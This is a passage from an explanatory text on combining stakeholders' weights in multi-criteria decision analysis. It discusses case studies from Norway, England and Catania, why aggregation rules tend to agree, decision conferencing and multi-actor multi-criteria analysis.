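| Professionals | 0.263 | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0.730 | 0.682 |
| Payers | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.060 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| Policy makers | 0.243 | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.730 | 0.682 |
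| Mean weights | 0.258 | 0.133 | 0.034 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

The new programme ranks first with every group's weights, and its lead hardly varies. It scored higher on seven of the eight criteria, and usual care scored slightly higher on the other, continuity of care. Starting from the patients' weights, usual care would rank first only if continuity's share of the total weight rose above about 83%.

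The weights did not quite match the scores, because respondents had not seen the scoring scale when they gave their answers. Islam and colleagues scored each programme by dividing its result on a criterion by the square root of the sum of both programmes' squared results. This spread the cost scores much further apart than the others, so cost accounted for about a sixth of the winning programme's lead among patients, who gave it only 2% of the weight. Correcting the mismatch would probably not change the winner, because nearly every criterion favours the same programme.

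There was more doubt about whether the programme worked. Only 86 of its patients and 41 of those in usual care took part in the follow-up, and none of the differences on the eight criteria was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers varied both the weights and the results at random, the programme came out ahead in 95% to 99% of simulations, depending on the group.

The eight criteria did not include autonomy, patients' sense of being in charge of their own lives. Patients in usual care did significantly better on it. Islam and colleagues included autonomy in a second analysis with swing weights, where it received quite a high weight, but the new programme still ranked first for all five groups.

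*Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues, 2015) describes the third case, in which seven people in Catania, Sicily, compared five ways of promoting cycling. Five of the people were university experts, one belonged to a cyclists' association and one worked for the city's transport company. They used the AHP, which required 79 pairwise comparisons from each person. The researchers combined the answers by taking a geometric mean of the comparisons, by taking a geometric mean of the individual priorities, and by majority voting on each pair of measures. All three methods gave the same ranking.

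The participants then did a second round using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing anonymous results from the rest of the group. For each weight, the facilitator gave them the range of the middle half of the group's answers and asked them to move towards it. One person who had given the environment a weight of 0.56 saw a range of 0.14 to 0.54 and lowered it to 0.50.

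Le Pira and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often each person's order for a pair of measures matched the group's. With seven people and ten pairs, there are 70 comparisons, and their agreement figures correspond to 61 matches in the first round and 63 in the second. The group ranking stayed the same, and the second round added only two matches after people had been asked to move closer together.

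### Why the rules agree

In the Norwegian and English cases, every group had the same first choice. Any rule that meets the Pareto condition must pick that alternative, so neither case could show whether the choice of rule affects the winner. In Catania, 87% of the individual comparisons already matched the group's ranking before the second round, which left little room for different rules to produce different rankings. Only the Mariner teams had clearly conflicting favourites, and in that case different rules put different alternatives first.

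Similar weights make such agreement likely. The five Norwegian groups' weights differ by at most 0.071 on any criterion, whereas the depot stakeholders' weights on environment run from 0.1 to 0.8. Le Pira and colleagues attribute their result to the participants' similar expertise and aims. They also simulated seven people who repeatedly saw the group's ranking and could adopt it. On a scale where 1 means that everyone has the group's ranking, final agreement was 0.89 or higher when the simulation started from the real participants' rankings and about 0.4 when it started from random ones.

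A short list and one strong alternative have a similar effect. The Norwegian study had two alternatives. The English study had four, of which screening was the best on five of the seven criteria and the mental health proposal was worse than each of the others on nearly every criterion. Disagreement about weights could therefore affect only the middle of the English ranking.

Dyer and Miles point out that sums and products of the same numbers are highly correlated even when the numbers are random. Eight of their nine rules used versions of the same utilities, so agreement among the rules is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent methods would be.

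Combining people into groups before comparing them hides some of the disagreement. Each English group included clinicians, managers and others, so any conflict between professions had been settled or averaged within the group. Each set of weights in the Norwegian figures represents a hundred or more people.

Parra, Arenas and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of dialysis centres*, found few significant differences between the weights of Spanish patients, clinicians and managers, but each group had only eight or nine people, so even large differences could have gone undetected. Individual weights varied a lot. Under the AHP, managers gave clinical measures such as the dialysis dose an average of 29.5 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 22.

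In that study, the weighting method changed the weights as much as the type of stakeholder did. When clinicians divided 100 points among five criteria, they gave 27 to clinical measures and 22 to patients' own reports of their quality of life. Under the AHP they reversed the order, giving patients' reports 32 points and clinical measures 25. The managers switched in the opposite direction. Two weeks later, the researchers showed participants both sets of results without saying which method had produced them. Sixteen of the 26 thought dividing points had reflected their preferences better, and six chose the AHP.

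Published cases probably overstate how often the rules agree. NASA had selected the Mariner experiments partly because they were compatible, and the teams had removed the pairs they disliked before the analysis began. The English proposals were invented to test a method, and most of the Catania panel came from one university. People in a bitter dispute also have less reason to volunteer for a workshop or let researchers publish the results. Analysts have a better story to tell when their method produces a clear answer than when their rules give three different winners. Even in published cases, stakeholders' rankings sometimes disagree, as they did in the Quebec disease study.

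### Sharing, comparing and aggregating

Many analysts avoid choosing an aggregation rule by not combining the weights mathematically. In 1997 Valerie Belton and Jacques Pictet distinguished three ways for a group to handle its members' differences. In sharing, the members discuss why they differ until they agree on an answer. In aggregating, they vote or calculate an average without necessarily discussing the reasons. In comparing, each member keeps a separate answer, and the group looks at the results side by side, perhaps to negotiate.

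A group can treat each part of the analysis differently. The depot stakeholders share their scores and aggregate their weights. The English workshop shared its criteria and averaged its five groups' weights. Islam and colleagues compared the five Norwegian groups without combining them. They asked whether one group's perspective should prevail or analysts should average the perspectives, but did not answer.

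### Decision conferencing

Decision conferencing is the best-known form of sharing. The people who matter to a decision meet, usually for one to three days, and build a single model together. A typical conference has these steps:

1. The decision maker and the analyst agree on the question and on whom to invite.
2. An impartial facilitator, with no stake in the answer, helps the group to settle the alternatives and the criteria.
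3. The participants who know most about each criterion score the alternatives, and the others can challenge them.
4. The group agrees on swing weights through discussion.
5. A computer calculates the ranking at once, and participants compare it with their own judgement, change doubtful inputs and see what happens.
6. The group agrees on what to do next, and the decision maker takes responsibility for it.

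The model only has to be good enough to resolve the problem. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* calls this a requisite model, and describes the analyst as a consultant on the process who works with an accountable decision maker and other key players. At the depot, a group choosing between A and B would only need to settle whether a point on the environment score is worth more than £100,000, the value at which the ranking of the two options changes.

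In 2006, Carlos Bana e Costa and colleagues published a case study of decision conferencing used to set priorities for public investment in social infrastructure. In 2007, Jyri Mustajoki, Raimo Hämäläinen and Kari Sinkko reported on two decision conferences about nuclear emergencies. The Mariner meeting was not a decision conference, because the analysts had prepared the calculations beforehand, but it illustrates the main argument for holding one. An average of the teams' answers could only have chosen among the 32 existing pairs. By talking, the group discovered the radio science team's unstated preference and improved the winning pair.

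The same openness gives some participants more influence than others, because someone who talks well or refuses to move can pull the agreed weights towards their own. If the depot group settles on weights of 0.45 for cost, 0.25 for safety and 0.30 for environment, B beats A by 57.5 points to 54.5, but a reader can't tell from the weights whether stakeholder 3 was persuaded or just outnumbered. Anonymous rounds like those in Catania reduce the pressure from dominant speakers, but asking people to move towards the middle also puts pressure on them.

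A conference may also end without agreement, and the decision maker or a few participants must then settle the weights. Whoever chose the participants has already influenced the result.

### Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis

Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA), associated with Cathy Macharis and colleagues in Brussels, compares the results of different stakeholder groups. Huang (2022) describes the method in *Stakeholder Involvement in Decision Making*, a doctoral dissertation that Macharis supervised. The organisers define the problem and the alternatives, then identify the key stakeholder groups. Each group weights its own criteria and assesses the alternatives. A single chart then shows every group's results, usually with one line per group, and representatives discuss whether they can agree.

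Giving each group its own criteria makes it easier to include people with different interests. A haulage firm might judge a delivery scheme on profit and punctuality, while residents judge it on noise and safety. Their weights apply to different criteria, so averaging them criterion by criterion would make little sense. An analyst could still average the groups' total scores, but would have to assume that a point of the firm's satisfaction is worth the same as a point of the residents'.

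Huang applied the method to city case studies in Oslo and Brussels. In Oslo, one alternative was to use electric freight bikes with small local depots, called micro-hubs. After finding which alternative each group ranked first, Huang used an optimisation model to look for changes in the groups' weights that would bring a chosen alternative to the top. The results give the facilitator a way to start a negotiation, because a group that would need to change its weights only slightly may be willing to accept the alternative. They don't give the group a reason to change its weights, and a facilitator who presents a small change as the correction of an error would be pressuring the group.

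In the depot decision, the council could see at once from the chart that B was everybody's second choice. The mean totals alone would have hidden this.

MAMCA avoids averaging between groups but not always within them. Its software can display an average result for a single group, such as local authorities, and a workshop may hear from only a few representatives of a large group. Huang warns that this can lose an unacceptable amount of information when the members have very different priorities, as citizens often do. The dissertation therefore proposes surveying people to rank the criteria. A calculation then sorts them into subgroups with similar rankings and picks a representative of each. The organisers still have to decide how many subgroups to use and how much weight each one gets.

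Someone also has to choose when the groups' lines on the chart cross. If the council builds at B after studying the separate results, it has acted as though stakeholder 3's share were in the range where B wins under averaging. Elected councillors may be the right people to make that judgement, and they can consider things the scores leave out. But they can make it without noticing or explaining it, whereas an analyst who averages the weights has to state the shares, and anyone can object to them.
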